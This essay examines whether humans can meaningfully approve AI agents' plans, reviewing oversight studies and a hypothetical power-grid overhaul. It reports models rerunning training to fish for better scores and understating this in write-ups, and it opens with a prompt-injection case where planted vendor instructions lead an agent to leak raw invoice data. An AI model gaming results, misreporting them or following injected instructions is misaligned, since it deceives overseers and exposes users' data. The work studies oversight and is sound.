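Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". While working, the agent reads a vendor's note with planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is forbidden only because the file contains the raw rows, which the agent added several steps earlier.

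Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used cases like this to compare four ways of asking for approval. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each display to 20 of them. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first display briefly described the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but joined the relevant steps in a short statement, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent would now send it to the auditor. People still had to judge whether the action was allowed.

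| Display | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the groups were too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for forbidden requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the stated consequence than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either display. This is discouraging because longer plans probably contain more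 such chains.

The statement also has to be true. It always was in the experiment, but in practice software would have to write it. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that traces where each file came from, and it flagged 107 of 120 forbidden requests. They have not yet tested whether people notice when the stated consequence is wrong. A reviewer given a wrong statement would be in much the same position as a patient whose surgeon gives her a slanted summary.

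### Understanding the steps

An earlier set of studies found that a better display can make people more confident without making them better at catching errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, with 12 technology company employees in each. In the third study, participants judged eight of the agent's answers, four of which were wrong. They saw the usual record of steps and screenshots for every answer. For half of the answers, they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

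When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, an effect of 0.18 standard deviations that could easily be chance. The paper's figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from two correct answers they had rejected with the old one.

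People who accepted a wrong answer were, however, more confident with the new display. They rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old display, a large effect of 0.85 standard deviations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks on the checklist raised confidence. A requirement got a tick if the agent's record listed it as met, even if it wasn't.

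Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a graph of the agent's actions. They asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge finished tasks, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles. People judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions when they had only the chat record, and in 15 of 23 when they also had the graph. Their scores on questions about the process rose from 57% to 82%.

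The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. In one task, the instructions mixed up where the relevant and irrelevant articles should go. One person in six noticed this without the graph, and five in six noticed it with the graph. The graph helped less when the agent mistook a fictional town on a CV for a European one, because a graph of the steps doesn't show that a town is invented.

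However, every task in this study contained an error, so someone who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score. The graph may also have led people to doubt correct work, which the study could not have detected.

Accuracy also varied with how people checked. Those who looked only at the final output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared it with the instructions or another source did so in 17 of 23. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so comparing may not explain the whole difference. One participant who missed an error likened the output to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry".

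### Plans that look right

Those participants were reviewing finished work. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), people saw plans before the agent acted. The 248 participants, recruited online, were given six everyday tasks in a simulation, using an agent built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very dated. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table gives the results for the 63. Their trust figures for the flawed plans are calculated from the published figures.

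| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan | People who trusted it | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Changing an alarm | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied between tasks, though success ranged from almost never to almost always. A person can understand every sentence of a plan and still not know what the software will do with it. The plan for the currency exchanges, for example, put both transactions in one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one out. The tutorial covered this rule, but anyone who forgot it would see nothing wrong with the plan. The plan for Japan was good, but the agent usually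 chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

He and colleagues counted people as right if they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one, and by that measure they were right about half the time. The measure seems to slightly underrate people who trusted the credit card plan, which worked in 78% of runs, and it overrates those who trusted the plan for Japan.

### Seeing what a plan means for oneself

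To appreciate a plan, a reviewer has to see how it affects her own situation. The first of the Magentic-UI studies came closest to testing this. Participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

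To catch such an assumption, the reviewer has to know that the agent has made it and ask whether it is true of her. Reading the steps carefully isn't enough. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see, so a list of assumptions seems a sensible remedy. Participants in the later Magentic-UI studies liked having one, but the family in the task was invented, so nobody risked paying the wrong price.

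Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or deny every action, and approved 40% of the seven overreaching ones. People in this group distinguished clearly between those actions: 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

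Yan treats every approval of an action nobody requested as a failure of protection. But the prompts clearly said what the agent would do, and a traveller might be glad of the phone call. Marking these approvals as wrong is uncomfortably close to the old reasonable-outcome test, which judged patients' capacity by whether their choices seemed reasonable. It would be more useful to know whether the people who approved reading private messages had thought about what was in them, though they could hardly have done so because the messages weren't theirs.

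Appreciation is therefore largely unmeasured. He and colleagues did ask how risky each task felt, and people who saw more risk trusted the plans less. A researcher could adapt the MacCAT-T to ask a reviewer what will change for her if the agent goes ahead, and whether she believes it.

### Comparing alternatives

People in these experiments judged a single plan or result and never had to choose between two plans, whereas patients are supposed to hear about the alternatives to an operation. The studies therefore provide very little evidence about reasoning as the MacCAT-T measures it.

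In the second Magentic-UI study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". That is a weak reason to accept an answer, since an agent can visit the right website, take sensible steps and still miss the line that matters. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a checklist of requirements. The displays came with different tasks, though, which may explain some of the gap.

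Participants also asked to see other routes the agent could have taken, sources it hadn't consulted and information it had failed to find. One complained that citations let readers check the agent's own path but not compare it with alternatives. A graph of the completed steps has the same drawback. An agent could instead show its proposed plan next to the best one it had rejected, and researchers could ask people to choose between them and explain why.

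### Refusing and amending

People reviewing an agent's action can usually approve or reject it, but they often want to change it instead. In the first Magentic-UI study, four of the 12 participants wished for a third option when the agent stopped for approval.

He and colleagues gave people that option, and it helped less than one would hope. Being able to edit a plan is of little use to someone who can't see what is wrong with it. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one. On the currency task, the share of correct results rose only from 0% to between 10% and 13%. On the alarm task, where the plan was already good, the share fell from about 92% to 79% because some people made the plan worse.

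Correcting the agent as it worked went better, at least for the trip to Japan, where correct results rose from about 5% to 22%. Similarly, in a 16-person experiment reported in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people who took part in each of a spreadsheet agent's decisions found errors that a review at the end would have missed. But this requires the person to stay at her desk, and delegating the work was supposed to save her that effort. Reviewing finished work is easier to fit into a day, but it comes too late to refuse an action that the agent can't undo.

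A second group in Yan's study decided in advance by setting standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall they blocked 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action individually. Yet people in both groups felt they had a high degree of control.

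Choosing "ask" was understandable, because these people didn't know what the agent would propose, but it only postponed the choice. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information, although that rule would have blocked two of the seven excessive actions without stopping anything useful.

Nobody tested whether people would give the same answer later. Some users of Magentic-UI changed their goals halfway through, for example by asking for extra dishes after seeing the menu. Changing one's mind like this is normal and no sign of incapacity, but it means that someone who approves a plan in the morning may not want its result by the afternoon.

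### When should an agent ask?

A person can't refuse an action that the agent never shows her. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well ten AI models judge when to consult the user. The test has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. For instance, the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder" can fairly be read to allow moving a thumbnail to the Trash, but not necessarily deleting it permanently.

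Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and the models' answers matched the majority label between 51% and 73% of the time. Always asking for permission would have matched it 48% of the time. Pochampally also compared each student with the other two and found agreement on 74% to 80% of the scenarios, so the best models came close to the students' level of agreement.

Agreement can be misleading, however. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for certain risky words, and it scored 69%, better than eight of the models. But many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the user could undo the action. The rule changed its answer in only 9 of 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded to the difference in 46% to 71%.

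Models were stricter than the students about actions the user hadn't requested. Removing the request made every model at least 78 percentage points less likely to act, while the students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. The people who welcomed the call to the airport would probably agree with the students.

All ten models asked the user less often when they had to do the tasks themselves than when they judged a proposed action. One went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. It isn't clear what caused the drop, because the two settings differed in several ways, including that nobody mentioned permission when the models were doing the tasks. Still, real agents mostly do tasks, so their answers to questions about permission may make them look more cautious than they are.

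Explicit rules largely solved the problem in simple cases. When a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models tested on this were right at least 97% of the time. A principal who wants to be consulted before the agent deletes anything should therefore say so. An "ask" rule makes the agent far more likely to consult her, though it may not stop her from approving too much.

A reviewer's answer also has to fit the question, so an approval button doesn't work for questions that "yes" can't answer. When a model did ask, Pochampally always replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." After a simple request for permission, the model went ahead 117 times out of 120. After a question about timing, it went ahead only a third of the time, because "yes" doesn't answer "now or tonight?"

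### Short tasks and known answers

The tasks in these experiments were small. The longest sequences in the approval study had 12 steps, and people took about four minutes to judge each Magentic-UI answer. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in a day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports more realistic evidence, from interviews with 17 developers about their own work. But those developers had also mostly given their agents fairly small tasks, and 12 of them worked for the same company.

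Participants had little to lose if they were wrong, and they didn't know the files or accounts involved. A programmer reviewing changes to her own company's systems would know more and care more, so she might do better. But she would rarely see anything dangerous, whereas half of the requests in the approval study were forbidden, which gave people a reason to stay alert. If only one request in 200 were dangerous and she refused 14% of the harmless ones, as participants did when the consequence was stated, she would turn down about 28 harmless requests for every dangerous one she saw. She would probably soon start approving more requests of both kinds.

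The researchers also assumed they knew the right answers, but at least one task had several reasonable ones. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Each is a sensible way to plan a family's visits. For many real plans, only the principal can say which result is correct, and an experiment that marks her against an answer key will miss this.

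Finally, these experiments measured what people understood, not what they were able to understand. Unlike patients in a MacCAT-T interview, the reviewers did not get a second explanation when they misunderstood something. Comprehension in the approval study was 25 percentage points higher with the best display than with the worst, so poor explanations probably account for a good part of the failures. To find out how much, researchers would have to explain a plan again to the people who misunderstood it and count how many still did.

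## An AI plan too complex for any approver to follow

Suppose an agent proposes to replace the control software of a regional power grid that supplies two million people, a much larger task than those in these experiments. The present software is old and handles solar power poorly, but it works. The overhaul would take 18 months and about 4,000 steps at 300 substations, and the agent would write a million lines of code.

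Engineers could undo most of the steps. In the tenth month, though, the agent would overwrite the programs in several hundred old relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when something goes wrong. The company could not restore those programs, because the manufacturer has closed and nobody kept copies.

Ingrid, an electrical engineer who has run the company's control room for 20 years, has to approve or refuse the plan. She is healthy, has two months to decide, and knows the grid better than anyone else. If she lacks the capacity to approve this plan, probably everyone does.

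### The scale of agents' work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. It has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and another year at that rate would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

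The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the data were analysed, but that a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Ordinary work seems to be harder for models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, extrapolated from METR's results, with the companies' own data. The estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

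So a single agent probably could not carry out the whole overhaul today. But a company can divide a large project among many agents, and an agent can propose a plan it could not complete. The speed at which Ingrid can check code is a much tighter limit. At 200 lines an hour, a million lines would take her 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

Models are also weakest at judgment, which is what she most needs from them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a task that takes judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came close to an acceptable standard. Deciding whether a region should accept a small risk of a long blackout in return for cheaper power also takes judgment, and there is no known correct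 answer to check the decision against.

### Testing the best-placed person

If an assessor gave Ingrid an interview like the MacCAT-T, she would do well on the basic questions about understanding. She can explain what the overhaul is for, in what order the work would happen, which steps are permanent, and that a serious fault could leave the region without power for days.

Ingrid can't explain how the new programs at 300 substations would act together if a storm brought down two lines at once, and the plan's safety depends on questions like that. Four thousand steps make about eight million pairs. If only one pair in 100,000 interacts dangerously, there are about 80 dangerous pairs to find, not counting combinations of three. Jenkins and colleagues expect this problem wherever many agents work together, because the number of interacting components may exceed what a human analyst can reason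 about. A second, clearer explanation helps many patients, but it would help Ingrid only a little.

Her appreciation is harder to judge. Mary Northern rejected what her doctors told her about her own feet, but Ingrid is more likely to accept too much of what she is told. She may repeat that the plan carries a 2% risk of a major failure without believing that it could happen to her grid, which has never had one. Appelbaum's question about why the doctor recommended a treatment would also be hard for her to answer, because she may not understand why the agent preferred this plan to another, whereas a patient has a fair idea of what doctors want and how they reach their recommendations.

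To reason about the plan, Ingrid has to compare it with the alternatives. The company could keep the old software for five more years, hire a conventional firm, or replace the software only in the areas with the most solar power. The agent has worked out its own proposal in far more detail than any of these. Ingrid can still draw a valid conclusion from the agent's figures, which is all that reasoning requires according to Berg and colleagues. But if she reasons from a false figure about relays, the assessor won't notice, because he doesn't know the true figure either.

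She can express a choice by signing a form. But her choice has to last for 18 months, and the agent will keep revising the plan as it runs into problems. By the summer, the agent may be doing work she never considered.

None of this would make Ingrid incapable under the Mental Capacity Act, since she has no impairment of the mind or brain. Her general abilities are excellent, but she lacks the specific ability to judge this plan, and neither rest nor extra time would help enough.

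### The argument that nobody passes

Ingrid's decision demands more ability for both of the usual reasons. It's extremely complicated, so there is more to understand, and the stakes are high, which raises the threshold further on the sliding scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the effect of the stakes with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. That is good enough for breakfast, where a failure means scrambled eggs, but it may not be if a failure would lose her a place at chef school, even though she is no worse at cooking. Similarly, if Ingrid judges ordinary upgrades correctly nine times out of ten, her record is good enough as long as she can reverse a mistake within an hour, but it is alarming when she can't and two million people would have to live with the result.

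In a hospital, a finding of incapacity transfers the decision to a surrogate who can make it. The power company has nobody more able than Ingrid to turn to. It could ask a second AI system to decide, but someone would have to approve that arrangement, which requires knowing whether the second system could be trusted with the grid. Ingrid is no better placed to judge this than she was to judge the plan.

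The policy scholar Ben Green has made a related argument about AI systems already in use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He thinks such rules can do harm because they make a faulty system look safe. He would require a government agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the system. On this view, Ingrid's signature could be worse than no signature, because the company's board may assume she checked the plan when they might otherwise have asked who had.

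### The argument that somebody can

Patients consent to operations they can't explain. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still don't fully know how they work, yet nobody concludes that all consent to surgery under anaesthetic is invalid. A standard of capacity that most adults would fail is also unacceptable in medicine, so one that everybody failed would be too.

Companies also approve projects that no single person understands. If Ingrid hired a conventional software firm, she wouldn't read its million lines of code either, and few people would say she lacked the capacity to sign the contract. Anyone who thinks she can't approve the agent's plan has to explain how the two cases differ.

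Part of the explanation is that someone else knows what patients and clients don't. A patient who hears that carotid surgery carries a 2% risk is relying on what happened to earlier patients with similar arteries. Anaesthetics have an even longer record. The software firm may have no such record with this grid, but its engineers each understand their own part of the work, and Ingrid can question them or sue the firm. The agent's plan is the first of its kind for this grid, and possibly no human understands even its parts. The problem is that nobody can vouch for the parts Ingrid can't follow, not simply that she can't follow them.

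The appeal to inclusivity is also weaker here than in medicine. Medicine sets standards that ordinary people can meet so that they can run their own lives. Ingrid is deciding about other people's electricity, and she has no personal right to rebuild the grid. If nobody met the standard, the plan couldn't go ahead in its present form, but people would keep control over their own bodies and homes. Research ethics committees already have a somewhat similar power to stop researchers from offering a trial that is too dangerous, even to willing volunteers with full capacity.

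If nobody meets the standard for approving the plan, the region has the drawback of keeping its ageing software. The sensible response is to change the plan until somebody can follow it well enough to approve it. As the agent has written it, the most that Ingrid or anyone else could honestly say is that they can't follow it but it looks fine, and that isn't enough for a permanent change to a power grid.

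### When refusal is the safer answer

If the sliding scale is right, a patient usually needs more ability to refuse a treatment than to accept it, because doctors mostly offer treatments that help. Ingrid, by contrast, needs more ability to approve the plan than to refuse it. Approving a plan she doesn't understand may cause a disaster that nobody can undo, while refusing it will leave the grid working much as it does now. Likewise, joining a risky research trial takes more capacity than staying out of it.

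The error-cost model from Joe's case, with invented numbers, shows how far apart the two thresholds could be. H is again the harm of honouring an answer that Ingrid wasn't able to give, and A is the wrong of overriding one that she was able to give.

| Ingrid's answer | H | A | Honour it if the chance that she has capacity exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and the old software works | 5 | 10 | 0.33 |
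| Approves | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Refuses, and the old software is failing | 60 | 10 | 0.86 |

A value of 10 for A may be too high, because a board that overrides Ingrid's approval only declines to rebuild its grid, whereas a surgeon who overrides Joe cuts into his body. If A is 2, the threshold for approval rises to about 0.98.

Ingrid could also refuse without comparing the options. Navin and colleagues would accept a patient's refusal if every treatment involved something the patient could not tolerate. Similarly, Ingrid might decide that her company should never make an irreversible change to its relays. She could refuse on that basis after reading one page of the plan. She couldn't approve the plan on the basis of one acceptable feature, because approving it means accepting all its other features too.

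The last row of the table shows that refusal is not always safe. If the old software has begun to cause blackouts each summer, approving and refusing both require a strong showing of capacity, and a delay may be as dangerous as a bad approval. Someone other than the agent or the company selling it should judge how urgent the problem is, because either could win over a cautious approver by persuading them that doing nothing is the greater risk.

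When doctors are unsure about a patient's capacity, Pugh recommends looking for more evidence about the patient. This would help little in Ingrid's case, because a longer interview would only confirm that she is clever and can't trace eight million pairs of steps. Better evidence about the plan would help more, as would changes that leave her with less to understand.

### Approving the gist

Under a gist standard, Ingrid would not need to follow the code. She would need to know roughly what the overhaul does, the main ways it could fail, how it compares with keeping the old software, and that the company can't turn back after the tenth month. She can understand all of that. But she would get the gist from the agent, whereas a patient gets it from a surgeon who understands the operation.

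Owen and Bye (2026) give a reason to worry about this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Their team at Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a method for training AI models that was as good as one people had recently published. Neither model had seen the published method, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement the human method produced, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none.

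Their write-ups made their work look better than it was. When the models got stuck, both repeated almost identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods at length without making clear that they did little or were not new. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups contained nothing directly untrue, but researchers still had to check every result.

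An agent could mislead Ingrid in the same way. It might correctly report that the new software had come through 10,000 simulated storms without a blackout, but omit that it had adjusted the simulation after each failure. She would then pass any test of understanding based on the report. The Epoch experiment covered one research task, which both models failed, so they had more reason to exaggerate than a model with a good plan would. But Ingrid can't rely on that difference, because she doesn't know whether the plan is good. She also can't run the overhaul a second time to see what happens, whereas the Epoch researchers could examine the models' records and exclude the repeated runs.

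A second agent could look for what the first left out. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that agents could seek criticism from other agents before taking risky actions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed a more formal version in *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. They hoped a person could recognise the better argument on a question she couldn't have answered alone. If the critic claimed that two substations would shut down together in a storm, Ingrid could have her engineers test that one claim in a few days. This seems the most promising way to improve a gist. It would fail if both agents misunderstood the old relays' behaviour in the same way, because neither would raise the subject.

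### Smaller steps that the company can undo

Ingrid could approve a much smaller step. The agent might install its software at one substation for a winter while the old software stayed in control, so engineers could compare the two programs' decisions. She would need to understand only that substation, which she already does, and she would learn how accurate the agent's forecasts are. After 20 substations, the company would have a record of the agent's performance, similar to a surgeon's record with earlier patients.

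Being able to undo each stage matters more than making it small. Suppose the approver divides the software overhaul into 40 stages, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault. The chance that at least one goes wrong is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). She can probably accept that risk if engineers can restore the old software within an hour, but not if the faults are permanent.

The relays need a different solution. The company could pay specialists to copy the old programs before the agent overwrites them, or it could install new relays and keep the old ones in a warehouse. Either would be expensive, but nobody can make this decision well, and the company would be able to reverse the change if Ingrid approved it by mistake.

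One weakness of working in stages is that some faults will appear only when most of the substations are running the new software and responding to one another. By then the grid will depend on both systems, and a half-finished overhaul may be more dangerous than either the old software or the new. Refusing to continue may therefore no longer be safe in the twelfth month, even though it was in the first. Ingrid should decide in advance how she would reverse each stage, and refuse any stage she couldn't reverse.

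The approver also has to consider the plan as a whole, as English judges do when they add up a series of gifts. Forty approvals of small changes can amount to an overhaul that she would have refused if she had seen it all at once.

### A panel of experts

Twelve engineers could divide the million lines among them and each finish in about ten weeks, if they also worked at 200 lines an hour. Specialists in relays, communications and security would notice things Ingrid would miss. They could also question one another, and they would understand what they described in their reports.

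But each expert would understand only part of the plan. The relay specialist might approve the relay programs assuming that signals arrive within a tenth of a second, while the communications specialist approved a network that sometimes takes half a second to deliver them. Someone has to look for mismatches like this, and the chair who combines the 12 reports faces a smaller version of Ingrid's problem. The experts may not be independent either. If they all use the same model to help them read the code, they could all miss the same fault.

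It's also unclear what it would mean for a panel to have capacity. The four abilities describe one person, and a panel's members may together have all the necessary knowledge without any of them being able to weigh it. It is easier to think of the experts as supplying evidence and to leave the decision with Ingrid, or with a public regulator who can answer to the two million people affected.

### Supported decision-making

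Disability law offers another model for helping someone who can't manage a decision alone. Under Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and governments must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. A supporter might explain a tenancy agreement in simple words, or help a man who can't speak to communicate what he wants. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further and called on governments to replace surrogates with support. Critics object that some people can't make certain decisions however much help they have.

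This approach is attractive for Ingrid because people start by asking what help she needs, rather than whether she is clever enough. An independent engineer could explain the agent's proposal in plain language, build a small model of the grid for her to experiment with, and draw up the alternatives in as much detail as the agent's plan.

Article 12 also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. On that principle, Ingrid's main source of help in judging the overhaul should not be the agent that proposed it or another product of the company that built the agent. The rule would be useful even for people with no disability.

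Support works best when a person knows what she wants but has trouble with the facts or with making herself understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Jaworska's argument that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things but can no longer work out how to pursue them, and that others should help them do so. Ingrid's position is slightly similar. She can say that hospitals must never lose power, that a short blackout every year is better than a small risk of a very long one, and that she would pay a good deal to keep the old relays. Supporters can turn those priorities into conditions the plan must meet.

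Ingrid's helpers can't tell her whether the plan meets the criteria unless they can judge it themselves. Article 12 protects a person's authority over her own life, so it doesn't entitle Ingrid to decide for a whole region, even with enough help.

### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians now accept some results before they understand them. In November 2026, Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, using an Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, believed the proof although he did not yet understand it. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he believed it because it had a certificate from Lean and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

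Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, and it checks line 900,000 as reliably as the first. The experts, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), instead produced a gist of the proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. They organised the argument around four main steps and accepted weaker numerical results than the original in order to bring out the ideas. They used Anthropic's public models while they worked on it.

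A computer can check a proof that no human understands. A month earlier, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results, some of them with Lean certificates. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. According to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at Ingrid's speed would take 87,000 hours, or about 50 years. Mathematicians can still rely on the proof, because they need only understand the short statement at the end and trust the checker.

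If engineers could prove the same sort of thing about the grid, Ingrid would have to understand only a page or two instead of a million lines. To some extent they can. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The agent could try to prove, for example, that the new software never disconnects both of the lines that supply a hospital, which is a claim Ingrid could read and know was important.

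But she would still have to ask what the proof assumes. The proof of seL4 assumed that the hardware worked correctly. A proof about the grid would need a mathematical description of the grid, and no program can check that the description matches 300 real substations, where switches rust and wiring diagrams go out of date. If the list of hospitals omits one that opened last year, that hospital can lose power even though the theorem is true. Pure mathematics doesn't have this problem, because the definitions are themselves the subject. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue for this kind of guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and accept that it requires a model of the world and a specification of acceptable effects as well as a verifier.

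People can also misread a correct theorem. After the Aaronson-Ambainis announcement, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the proof rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. Ingrid could make a similar mistake by reading "the software never disconnects both lines" as "the hospital never loses power".

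Machine checks are probably still the best remedy for the part of the plan that Ingrid can't follow, since they can cover every combination of steps within the model. Engineers would have to test the model against the real grid, which they could do during the trial at the first substations. Someone would also have to decide which properties were worth proving, and Ingrid is well able to do that.

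### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, and its list of these includes systems used as safety components in supplying electricity. An agent that only writes software for Ingrid to install might not be on the list, but an AI system that the overhaul left in charge of the relays probably would be.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it safely. Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, here the power company. The company must assign oversight to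 people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. This resembles the sliding scale in that riskier systems need more oversight, but the Act doesn't require their overseers to understand more. It also has no equivalent of the MacCAT-T for testing overseers. The Act comes closest to a fixed rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

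How much the Act would require of Ingrid depends on what it means to interpret an output correctly. If she must know what a million lines of code will do, nobody can oversee the agent and the company can't lawfully use it. If she only has to know what such agents are generally good and bad at, a training course might be enough, and she could approve the plan while understanding it no better than she does now. The requirement that she be able to reverse the output is more definite, and it is hard to meet when the plan is to overwrite relays permanently.

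Jenkins and colleagues also see a difficulty in how the Act divides duties between providers, users and other parties. One company may have built the model, another the tools it uses, and a third may hold the logs. Ingrid might see only the final result of something that went wrong much earlier, in a part of the system her company doesn't control. Jenkins and colleagues recommend working out who may suspend or withdraw an approval, and when a single approval is enough and when someone must keep renewing it. One signature at the start is not enough for an agent that revises its plan for 18 months.

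These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, including electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. If Ingrid's company were in the EU and began the overhaul in January 2027, the agent would overwrite the relays that October, before the power company had any duty under Article 26 to assign a competent person to oversee the agent.
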